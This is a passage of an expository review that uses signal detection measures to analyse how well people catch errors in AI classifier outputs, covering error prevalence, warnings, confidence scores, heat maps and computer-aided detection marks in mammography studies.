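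In signal detection terms, this would appear as greater reluctance to flag. But c alone cannot show whether people now demand stronger evidence of an error or find both right and wrong answers more convincing, because the two changes affect hits and false alarms in the same way. They may need different remedies, since telling people to flag more readily addresses the first problem but not one-sided research.

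Final accuracy was 73% with the list of points and 74% without it. A separate group of only ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more. They ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. In the group that saw GPT-4's answers but no list, the standard deviation was only 4 points, as one would expect if most people usually followed the model.

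### Why rare errors make people reluctant to flag

These studies differ in how many of the outputs were wrong. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) showed 74 people 160 images with labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and let them keep or replace each label. They chose the images so that half of the labels were wrong, and they cropped and blurred half of the images.

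On clear images, people replaced 93% of the wrong labels and 13% of the right ones, for a d′ of 2.6. On blurred images, they replaced 69% and 40%, for a d′ of 0.7. In both cases c was slightly below zero, so they were a little too ready to replace labels, even though doing so required typing. The next table compares their average over all images with the results of the other studies. All d′ and c values are calculated from published percentages or counts.

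| Study | Outputs wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau | 20% | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 25% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ingram and colleagues | 50% | 0.81 | 0.26 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Beck and colleagues | 57% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

People were reluctant to flag outputs in the two studies with fewer errors and roughly neutral in the other two. Four studies with such different tasks cannot establish a cause. People in the two studies with fewer errors had also been told that the system was usually right, so the instructions may have mattered more than the number of errors. That would fit with the finding that a run of bad outputs changed so little.

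Better evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target among other objects and the researcher controls how often the target is present. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

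A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), concluded that the cause was a shift in criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. People who rarely find a target come to expect none and need more evidence before they say "yes". Several attempts to improve their criterion failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. Afterward, people kept a good criterion for a while even though targets were rare again.

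A person reviewing a classifier's labels is in a similar position, but has another reason to hesitate to flag errors. The labels come from a system with a good record, whereas no one has already judged a suitcase safe when a screener sees it. If the reviewer cares only about accuracy, she should flag less as errors become rarer, as the ideal reviewer would. This becomes a problem when her employer wants her to catch rare but serious errors.

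### From a test with many errors to a job with few

Researchers like to make half of the outputs wrong so that they have plenty of errors to score. But the hit rate in such a test may be a poor estimate of the hit rate in a job where 2% of the outputs are wrong.

A reviewer with the average scores from the study by Ingram and colleagues flags 81% of wrong labels and has a d′ of 1.5. At an error rate of 2%, the best c for accuracy would be 2.6, but people tend to adjust too little. If she raised her c to only half that value, 1.3, her hit rate would fall to 29% and her false-alarm rate to 2%. Out of 1,000 outputs, she would catch about 6 of the 20 errors, even though she could tell wrong labels from right ones as well as she did in the test.

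Her sensitivity may also change, because she may look less carefully if nearly every output is right. The errors in an experiment may also differ from those in ordinary use. To make half of the labels wrong, a researcher has to select a classifier's mistakes, invent some, or use a weak classifier, and AlexNet's wrong labels may be easier to reject than the rare mistakes of a much better system. Participants in an experiment about errors probably also expect to find some, unlike someone who has checked outputs for years as a job.

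A test at the real error rate avoids these problems but needs 1,000 outputs to include 20 errors. A cheaper approach is to measure d′ in a test with many errors and the false-alarm rate on the job, where right outputs are plentiful. If the d′ carries over, the hit rate on the job follows:

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

With a d′ of 1.5 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the formula again gives a hit rate of 29%. It assumes a z-ROC slope of 1. If the slope is 0.6, because wrong outputs vary more than right ones, the same test result predicts a hit rate of about 51%. The prediction depends more on the slope as the job's false-alarm rate gets further from the test's, so a researcher extrapolating this far should collect confidence ratings and estimate the slope.

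## What hints change

Reviewers who miss too many errors might do better with a hint, meaning any information intended to help them spot errors. A hospital could tell its reviewers that the classifier errs on 10% of X-rays, or show a confidence score beside each label. The error rate is the same for every X-ray, so it doesn't help distinguish wrong labels from right ones. The score varies between X-rays and may tend to be lower when the label is wrong.

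A general hint, such as the error rate, should mainly affect c. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 assumes that 30% of the labels are wrong, then learns that only 10% are. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, her best c rises from 0.56 to 1.46. She should then flag 24% of the wrong labels instead of 57%, and 1% of the right ones instead of 9%. Her d′ can change only if the hint alters her effort or strategy, for example by making her examine X-rays whose labels she would otherwise have accepted at a glance.

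An item-specific hint, such as a confidence score, can raise d′ directly. Let h be the d′ that someone would get by using the hint alone. If the hint and the reviewer's own evidence are independent, given whether the output is right, at best they combine like the evidence of two judges:

d′(with hint) = √(d′² + h²)

With a d′ of 1.5 and an h of 1, this gives 1.8. If the scores are unrelated to whether the labels are right, h is 0 and she gains nothing, even though she sees a different number each time. She may do worse if she pays attention to them.

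Some general hints can also raise d′ because reviewers can apply them to individual cases. For example, a reviewer told that "the classifier often errs on blurred X-rays" can check each X-ray for blur.

### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people played clinicians and sorted invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. Above each sample was a label from a supposed AI system, which was right on 50 of the 60 samples. Within each experiment, the ten samples it got wrong all had the same mix of cells, which was 40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment and the reverse in the other two.

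In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

Vicente and Matute report how often people misclassified each mix, which is enough to estimate d′ and c. Misclassifying a wrongly labelled sample counts as a miss. For false alarms, the table uses only the samples with the opposite mix, which were correctly labelled and about as close to an even split as the mislabelled ones. Including the easier samples would make false alarms look rarer.

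| Experiment | Information about errors | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.71 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 0.80 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 0.87 | 0.07 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | None | 0.70 | 0.06 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | General warning | 0.83 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | None | 0.65 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | General warning | 0.68 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

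People who received a warning had a lower c in all three experiments. In the first two, d′ was also higher, which a change of criterion alone would not produce. Effort could explain the higher d′, because people who judge more of the samples themselves can score higher overall without being any better at judging tissue. Suppose someone judges 70% of the samples herself and accepts the label on the rest without looking. If she catches 96% of the wrong labels and rejects 4% of the right ones among the samples she judges, her overall hit and false-alarm rates are 0.67 and 0.03, for a d′ of 2.4. If a warning leads her to judge 90% of the samples herself, the rates become 0.86 and 0.04, and d′ rises to 2.9.

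This explanation is plausible because the task was easy. In the third experiment, people who worked without labels misclassified only 4% of the samples that the system got wrong, compared with about a third for those who saw the labels.

The evidence that warnings work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The general warning had a significant effect in the second experiment, but in the third, which repeated the second with an extra control group, it made no significant difference while the labels were on the screen.

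Participants then sorted 25 more samples without labels. In the third experiment, people who had seen no warning still misclassified 24% of the samples with the critical mix. The rate was 15% for people who had seen a warning and 6% for people who had never had labels. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from adopting the system's bias, because only the group without a warning differed significantly from the group without labels. But testing the warning requires comparing the groups with and without it, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

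The effects may have been modest partly because people already knew the system made mistakes. In the first experiment, people given no information estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they accepted more of the wrong labels than either other group. A warning adds little if reviewers have already noticed that the system makes errors, which may also be why the sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's study barely changed c.

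### Telling people which way a system leans

A system that detects something dangerous usually raises many false alarms so that it misses little. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether telling people about this bias helps. Seventy adults looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained one. In two blocks of 100 images, an automated system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Its d′ was 2.0 and its accuracy was 83% in both blocks, but its bias differed, with 6 false alarms and 11 misses in one block and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in the other.

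Half of the participants learned before each block whether the false-alarm rate would be 12% or 24%. Telling people the rate had no significant effect on d′. The signal in this study is a mine, not a mistake by the system, so d′ and c describe people's final answers about mines.

Knowing the rate did affect response bias. (Knocton and colleagues call their index β, but their formula is the one for c.) Among people who did not know the rate, c fell from 1.12 to 1.01 when the system raised more false alarms, meaning they became more willing to report a mine. Among those who knew, it fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. People without the information apparently shifted in the same direction as the system, while the others made some allowance for its bias.

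Making an allowance was sensible because a mine was less likely in the block with more false alarms, whether or not the system had drawn a box. Among images with a box, 45 out of 57 contained a mine in that block, compared with 39 out of 45 in the block with fewer false alarms. Among images without a box, 5 out of 43 contained a mine, compared with 11 out of 55. People should therefore have wanted more evidence of their own before reporting a mine in the block with more false alarms.

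Information about a system's bias is also a partly specific hint, because it has different implications for images with and without a box. In the block with more false alarms, 21% of the boxes were wrong, while the system was wrong about 12% of the images without a box. Someone who flagged every box and nothing else would have had a d′ of 0.44 for spotting the system's errors. Knocton and colleagues do not separate people's answers by whether the system had drawn a box, so their results do not show whether anyone used the hint in this way.

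Two other details limit the result. In the published instructions, the higher false-alarm rate goes with finding "fewer" mines, when it actually went with finding more. This may be a slip in the paper, but if participants heard it, they were partly misinformed. The system also didn't make people more accurate. They were right on 81% and 82% of the images with it, and on 84% in a block without it.

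### Confidence scores

A good confidence score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity and measure it with the AUC of the scores. They distinguish it from calibration, which is the match between scores and actual success rates. A system that is right on 66% of its answers and reports 66% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, and its score is effectively a general hint because it is the same for every answer.

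The d′ from using the score alone, h, equals √2 × z(AUC). An AUC of 0.76 gives an h of 1.0, 0.89 gives 1.7 and 0.99 gives 3.3. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 on her own could reach 1.8, 2.3 or 3.6 with scores that have these AUCs, if she used them perfectly and their evidence was independent of hers.

Li and Steyvers tested 110 people with a simulated assistant. On each of 100 trials, participants watched moving dots in four colours, chose the most common colour, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the right answer. The last column of the table applies Li and Steyvers's formula for an ideal user, simplified by assuming that the user is equally sure of her own answer on every trial.

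| Assistant's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People did better with more informative scores, although the assistant's answers were no more accurate. They also did better with the assistant that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99 than with the more accurate assistants whose AUC was 0.89 or lower. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that people knew when to rely on their own judgement.

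Participants came close to the simplified ideal and slightly exceeded it in the first row. People can beat it because they know that some of their answers are shakier than others. Participants may also have learned from feedback how to read the scores, and reviewers at work often don't get that feedback. Li and Steyvers report accuracy rather than hits and false alarms, so the change in people's d′ for spotting errors is unknown.

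A score is much less useful to someone who can't do the task. If the reviewer is only guessing, she should accept every answer, and the AUC makes no difference.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) shows how people use confidence scores. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 members of the public to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34, an image classifier. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of animals and objects, and the rest saw only dogs of 120 breeds. All five groups in each half saw the classifier's confidence score, and four also saw another hint.

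The appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* gives results by confidence level for the group with only a score. On ImageNet photographs with a score below 30%, people flagged 79% of the wrong labels and 24% of the right ones. With scores between 40% and 60%, they flagged 59% and 11%, and with scores of 80% or more, 43% and 8%. Across these three levels, d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.4 to 1.2, and c rises from −0.1 to 0.5 to 0.8, so people wanted much stronger evidence before they overruled a label with a high score.

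An item-specific hint can therefore work by moving the criterion separately for each output. If most labels with low scores are wrong, the reviewer flags most readily where errors are most likely, and her d′ over all outputs rises. In this test, however, the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong labels at each level of confidence, so the scores had almost no value and relying on them did harm. The photographs may also have differed in how they looked to people, so without a group that saw no scores, it is impossible to tell how much of the shift in c the scores caused.

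### Heat maps and similar images

Researchers have put more effort into hints that explain an output. A heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. Another method shows similar images from the training data. For a photograph labeled "lorikeet", for example, the reviewer would see the three training photographs of lorikeets that the network treats as most similar.

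Nguyen and colleagues tested both, using two well-known types of heat map, GradCAM and EP. Another group saw heat maps from a separate program that picks out the most prominent object without any information from the classifier. The table shows d′ and c for unaltered photographs, calculated from each group's overall percentages. Half of the labels were wrong.

| Hint besides the score | H (objects) | F (objects) | d′ (objects) | c (objects) | H (dogs) | F (dogs) | d′ (dogs) | c (dogs) |
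|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GradCAM heat map | 0.59 | 0.11 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| EP heat map | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Unrelated heat map | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Similar images | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

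On everyday objects, people shown similar images had the highest d′, 0.24 above the group shown only a score, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. On dogs, the similar images raised c instead, so people accepted more labels, right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

A hint that looks the same for right and wrong labels cannot raise d′, however accurately it shows what the network used. If the network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", the reviewer sees three example photographs of lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. But if the network confuses two similar breeds of dog, the three examples look almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most people take this as confirmation. Heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right.

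Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar images and EP heat maps hurt people's performance on dogs. But their comparison included images altered to fool the network, so about two thirds of the labels were wrong, and accepting more labels lowers accuracy when most are wrong. They also estimated accuracy for the full collection of unaltered dog photographs, in which about 77% of the labels are right. On that collection, the group shown similar images scored 82.9% and was the only group to beat the 81.1% that the network could reach by rejecting its own low-confidence labels. The same hint therefore looks harmful or helpful depending on the error rate, mainly because it changed how readily people accepted labels.

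Shifts in criterion may explain some of the conflicting results in the wider literature. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, describes studies in which the maps helped only when the system was right and others in which they helped only when it was wrong. A higher criterion for reporting an error could produce the first pattern on its own, and a lower one could produce the second.

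Explanations may also help people predict a classifier's answer before they see it. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, 160 people saw a photograph with two labels and guessed which one a network had chosen. The other label was the true one if the network was wrong, or the category it most easily confused with the true one if it was right. Some people also saw heat maps, four example images from the two categories, or both.

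To predict an error, a person who recognises the object chooses the label that doesn't fit it. The table shows hit and false-alarm rates for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. The errors are the classifier's mistakes on photographs from ImageNet-A.

| Hint | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Heat maps | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 0.82 |
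| Examples | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.09 | 0.62 |

Folke and colleagues conclude that heat maps and examples both help people catch errors, and both did raise the hit rate. But people who saw examples also predicted many more errors that did not occur, and their d′ was lower than that of people who saw no hint. Heat maps mostly made people more inclined to expect an error. They may also have raised d′, but the gain is small, and the conversion to d′ is rough because the alternatives people were offered differed between right and wrong outputs.

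A program with access to the network's answer selected the examples to lead a simulated learner to that answer, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in practice. If even these examples lowered d′, less carefully chosen ones may not do better.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) also found little benefit from heat maps. People who saw them learned about some of the image features that a network responds to, but this helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

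### When a hint changes what people see

The formula for combining a hint with the reviewer's own evidence assumes that the hint leaves that evidence intact. Glasgow and colleagues found signs that it may not. Their 149 participants looked at 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they decided whether it was about baseball and predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball. In the last two blocks, half of the participants also saw, with each photograph, the four others that the classifier's network placed closest to it.

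These neighbours improved predictions. In the last block, people who saw them predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, compared with 12.8 for the others. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the category the classifier chose, and tended to mislead people when they belonged to another category.

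People who saw neighbours also became worse at judging the photographs themselves. Over all three blocks, they were right about baseball 94.9% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the other group. This understates the effect, because the first block had no neighbours. They scored 98.9% in that block, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. On one photograph, only 56% of them gave the right answer, compared with 99% of people who saw the photograph alone.

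This could make someone checking labels worse at spotting errors, since that depends on how well she can do the task herself. If she favours neither answer, a fall from 98% to 93% correct lowers her d′ from 4.1 to 3.0. The neighbours would have to provide a good deal of information about the classifier's errors to make up for that drop.

Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category, so the harm would probably be smaller with randomly selected photographs. Some participants may also have mixed up the two questions and given the classifier's likely answer as their own. Either way, a study of hints should also ask people for their own answer, because a hint that seems to reveal the classifier's reasoning may only be leading people to adopt the classifier's answer.

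### Recommendations and the choice of signal

A classifier's output can act as a hint when people are answering the same question. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller asked 290 people to look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups saw an AI recommendation, which came alone for one group, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty for another, and with tools for exploring other interpretations for the third. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The recommendations were right 70% of the time.

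Compared with the group without help, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploration tools. It was not significantly lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. The design had no significant effect on d′, although a real effect could easily have gone undetected with 20 trials per person.

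The signal in this study is a theme in a word puzzle. The lower c therefore means that people were more willing to say a theme was present, not that they were more willing to flag the system's errors. They could have accepted more recommendations of "present", which would mean flagging less, or overruled more recommendations of "absent", which would mean flagging more. To find out which happened, Benk and Miller would have to calculate separate rates for each recommendation, as for the "fracture" and "no fracture" labels in the X-ray example.

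Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias, but it moved people closer to the best criterion if themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. The model's baseline c was 1.16, which means that people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The recommendations lowered c by 0.34, to about 0.8, so people were still reluctant.

Researchers have begun to use the same indices for language models that review other models' work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from Li and Steyvers's, does treat a wrong answer as the signal. Some of the automated reviewers rejected more right answers when given more detailed accounts of how an answer was reached, while hit rates stayed at 99% or above. This study applies the method to models, so it is not evidence about people.

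## What filtered and highlighted displays change

A filtered display changes how much of the material a reviewer sees or how easily she sees it, whereas a hint does neither. A hospital's software might show her only the X-rays that a classifier labeled "fracture". It might show every X-ray with a box around each suspected fracture, or with everything else dimmed. It could also alter the image, for example by removing fine detail.

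### Showing only what the classifier selected

Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. A classifier finds 80 of the fractures and also labels 90 intact bones "fracture", so it makes 110 errors. If a reviewer sees only the 170 X-rays labeled "fracture", she can catch at most 90 of the errors (82%), however skilled she is, because she never sees the 20 missed fractures.

Suppose she flags 81 of the 90 wrong outputs on her screen and 8 of the 80 right ones. The table shows her scores for the displayed outputs and for all outputs, counting every hidden output as accepted.

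| Outputs counted | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 170 displayed | 81 of 90 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| All 1,000 | 81 of 110 (74%) | 8 of 890 (0.9%) | 3.00 | 0.87 |

The first row describes her skill on the X-rays she saw, but its values would be the same whether the classifier had missed 5 fractures or 500. Counting all 1,000 outputs inflates d′ to 3.00, because she gets credit for accepting 810 correct "no fracture" outputs that she never saw. It also makes her appear reluctant to flag, although she had no bias on the outputs she did see.

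A study of such a display should therefore report d′ for the displayed outputs only and state that limit. It should also report how many of all 110 errors the reviewer caught, separately for the two kinds: 81 of the 90 false detections and none of the 20 missed fractures. The separate figures are needed because the overall percentage caught can rise mainly because the classifier makes many more errors of the kind the reviewer sees. With a lower threshold, the same classifier might find 95 fractures and label about 285 intact bones "fracture". The reviewer could then catch up to 285 of 290 errors, or 98%.

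The hospital will also want to know how accurate the final decisions were. The classifier alone would have reported 80 of the 100 fractures, along with 90 false detections. The reviewer overturned 8 of the correct detections and 81 of the false ones, which left 72 fractures and 9 false detections.

To count the missed fractures, somebody has to check the 830 hidden X-rays, or at least a random sample of them. A sample of 100 would contain two or three missed fractures on average, and none about 7% of the time.

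### Boxes around suspected cancers

If a program marks regions and leaves every image on view, the reviewer can still find a target that the program missed. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software works this way, marking suspicious areas for a radiologist to inspect. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested how well people find missed targets in mammograms (breast X-rays).

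Each of Kunar's two experiments had 20 participants, who averaged about 19 years old and had no training in reading mammograms. After a short lesson, they decided whether each image contained a cancer. They saw 1,000 images in each of two conditions, and 100 of these contained a cancer that Kunar had copied from a real case. Red boxes represented the software's marks. Participants knew that the boxes could be wrong, but received no feedback during the experiment.

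The signal in this study is a cancer, not a mistake by the software. The last column of the table shows which answer would amount to flagging the software's output.

| Image | Box | Number of images | Software's output | Answer that flags the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | On the cancer | 60 | Right | "Absent" |
| Cancer | Somewhere else | 20 | Wrong | Unclear |
| Cancer | None | 20 | Wrong | "Present" |
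| No cancer | Somewhere | 225 | Wrong | "Absent" |
| No cancer | None | 675 | Right | "Present" |

The software was wrong on 265 of the 1,000 images, and 225 of those errors were boxes on images without a cancer. A single hit rate for all errors would therefore depend mostly on how often people dismissed those boxes, and only slightly on how often they noticed cancers that the software missed.

In the first experiment, the boxes either appeared with the image or were available on request. In the request condition, people gave an answer, chose whether to see the boxes, and could then change their answer. People missed fewer cancers with automatic boxes than with boxes on request (26% versus 32%), but they had a higher false-alarm rate (30% versus 17%). People asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, so the request condition mostly measured unaided performance.

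Wrong boxes raised the false-alarm rate in both conditions. People made more false alarms on wrongly marked images when they had asked to see the boxes than when the boxes appeared automatically. They may have asked mainly when they were unsure, which would make these images harder than average.

In the second experiment, Kunar compared automatic boxes with boxes that always appeared after a first answer. People missed 29% of the cancers with automatic boxes and 21% with later ones, and false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. When the box was on the cancer, they missed 6% with automatic boxes and 11% with later ones. The overall figures imply that they missed between 40% and 64% of the other cancers with automatic boxes, and between 26% and 36% with later ones. The lower figures apply if Kunar averaged the three kinds of cancer image equally, and the higher ones if Kunar weighted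 each kind by its number of images.

Surprisingly, the later boxes helped most on images where the box was in the wrong place. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", without saying where the cancer was, so someone who changed her answer to "present" because of a box around healthy tissue would score a hit despite accepting the software's mistake. This may have happened often. Second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for first answers, and Kunar thinks that people trusted the box instead of searching again. Kunar suggests that future studies ask people to click on the cancer, which would show whether they had found it.

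d′ did not differ overall between automatic boxes and either alternative. It was highest when the box was correct and lowest when the box was wrong, which mainly shows how closely people followed the boxes, like the d′ values for right and wrong labels in Peters and Scharlau's study. Kunar also reports that c was higher with automatic boxes than with either alternative, chiefly when the box was wrong. People were thus more reluctant to report a cancer.

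The average error rates from the first experiment suggest the opposite, giving a c of −0.06 with automatic boxes and 0.24 with boxes on request. Averaging across people can distort c, and so can the choice of which false alarms to pair with which hits. Cancer images came with three kinds of cue and cancer-free images with only two, so there is no obvious way to match hits with false alarms for all three. Kunar calls the d′ and c results of the second experiment puzzling when compared with the error rates. The separate miss and false-alarm rates are probably safer to rely on here.

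Kunar interprets the many misses on badly marked images as over-reliance on the software. An earlier experiment by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the box. But some reliance is sensible, because only 20 of the 695 images without a box contained a cancer, compared with 80 of the 305 with one. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, an ideal reader with a d′ of 2 would miss 78% of the cancers on images without a box and 31% on images with one. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same reader would miss 35% and 5%. The participants were not told how to weigh misses against false alarms, so their miss rates alone do not prove that they relied on the boxes too much.

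Kunar recommends that clinics show the marks only after a first look, as American rules already require. But a reader who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully at first. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues call this a safety-net effect in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019). According to Kunar, their eye-tracking data supported it, because people's first search covered less of the image than a search without any software. Kunar's participants still missed fewer cancers overall with the later boxes, but the doubt about wrongly placed boxes applies to that comparison too.

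### Graded highlighting

A box around a region looks the same whether the classifier's confidence is high or low. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) write that experts typically reject this "hard" highlighting. They tested a "soft" version, which makes each region more or less prominent according to the classifier's confidence. On both artificial and natural images, soft highlighting led to better performance than boxes.

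Soft highlighting gives people more information, but that should improve accuracy only slightly. In the earlier X-ray example, knowing the strength of the classifier's evidence raised the best possible accuracy only from 87% to 89%. A much larger advantage would have to come from how people search or from a greater willingness to use the highlighting.

Soft highlighting also risks making targets that the classifier overlooked harder to see, because dimming reduces their contrast. Boxes mostly avoid this risk because they leave the rest of the image unchanged. If dimming lowered a reviewer's d′ for overlooked targets from 1.5 to 1.0, she would find 69% of them instead of 77%, assuming no response bias. Because the classifier cannot help her find these targets, a comparison of displays should report misses separately for targets to which the classifier gave low confidence.

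### Do people search unmarked areas less?

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, ran two experiments that tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers as they searched for a target in displays with or without marks. In both experiments, people with marks looked at less of the display. In the first, they also missed more of the unmarked targets than people who had no marks.

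Radiologists show a similar change. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) compared how twelve radiologists read mammograms with and without an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With the AI system, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the area with the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. Their AUC for telling women with cancer from women without it rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

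Searching less of the image did no visible harm in this study, because the AI system usually directed attention to the right place. The averages do not show what happened to cancers that the system missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, examined such cancers separately. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme judged 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with AI support. The set included 14 cancers that the AI system had missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it had wrongly marked. With AI support, readers detected a median of 39% of the missed cancers, down from 71% when they read alone.

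An overall hit rate could easily hide a loss of this size. Suppose an AI system marks 90% of cancers, and readers' hit rate on the marked cancers rises from 85% to 90% as a result. If their hit rate on the other 10% falls from 71% to 39%, their overall hit rate still rises from 84% to 85%.

The study's results for false marks are harder to explain. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly marked cases with AI support, up from 21% without it. If they had followed the marks, this figure should have fallen. Readers reported fewer cancers both where the AI system had missed one and where it had marked one that wasn't there. If the medians are treated as ordinary rates, c for reporting a cancer rises from −0.68 to 0 on these 28 cases, and d′ falls from −0.25 to −0.56. d′ is negative because the AI system had got all these cases wrong and their appearance evidently misled people too.

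One possible reason is that a low score reassures readers even when it comes with a mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI system had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on the mammogram without AI support, but only two did with AI support. Every reader worked without AI support first, though, so they may also have become more cautious about reporting cancers for some other reason.

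Readers' eye movements changed very little in this study. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI support and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, though Taib and colleagues' conference abstract reports this for the wrongly marked cases, while AuntMinnie's account of the later journal paper reports it for the missed cancers. Pesapane concludes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the search itself "contracted", but fixation rate and duration don't measure how much of the breast readers examined.

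Boxes can also make people look at more of an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes, then again without them at least two weeks later. With boxes, their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, and they took 4.9 seconds longer per image. This comparison includes only X-rays with a correctly marked lesion. Because the session with boxes always came first, some of the difference may be due to practice.

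Matsumoto and colleagues' accuracy figures are enough to calculate how well each radiologist noticed the errors in the boxes. In the next table, a hit is a right final answer where the boxes were wrong, and a false alarm is a wrong final answer where the boxes were right. The table leaves out 12 images that had both an unmarked lesion and a box elsewhere.

| Radiologist | Hits (of 24) | False alarms (of 144) | d′ | c |
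|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 29 | 1.65 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 1.63 | 0.27 |

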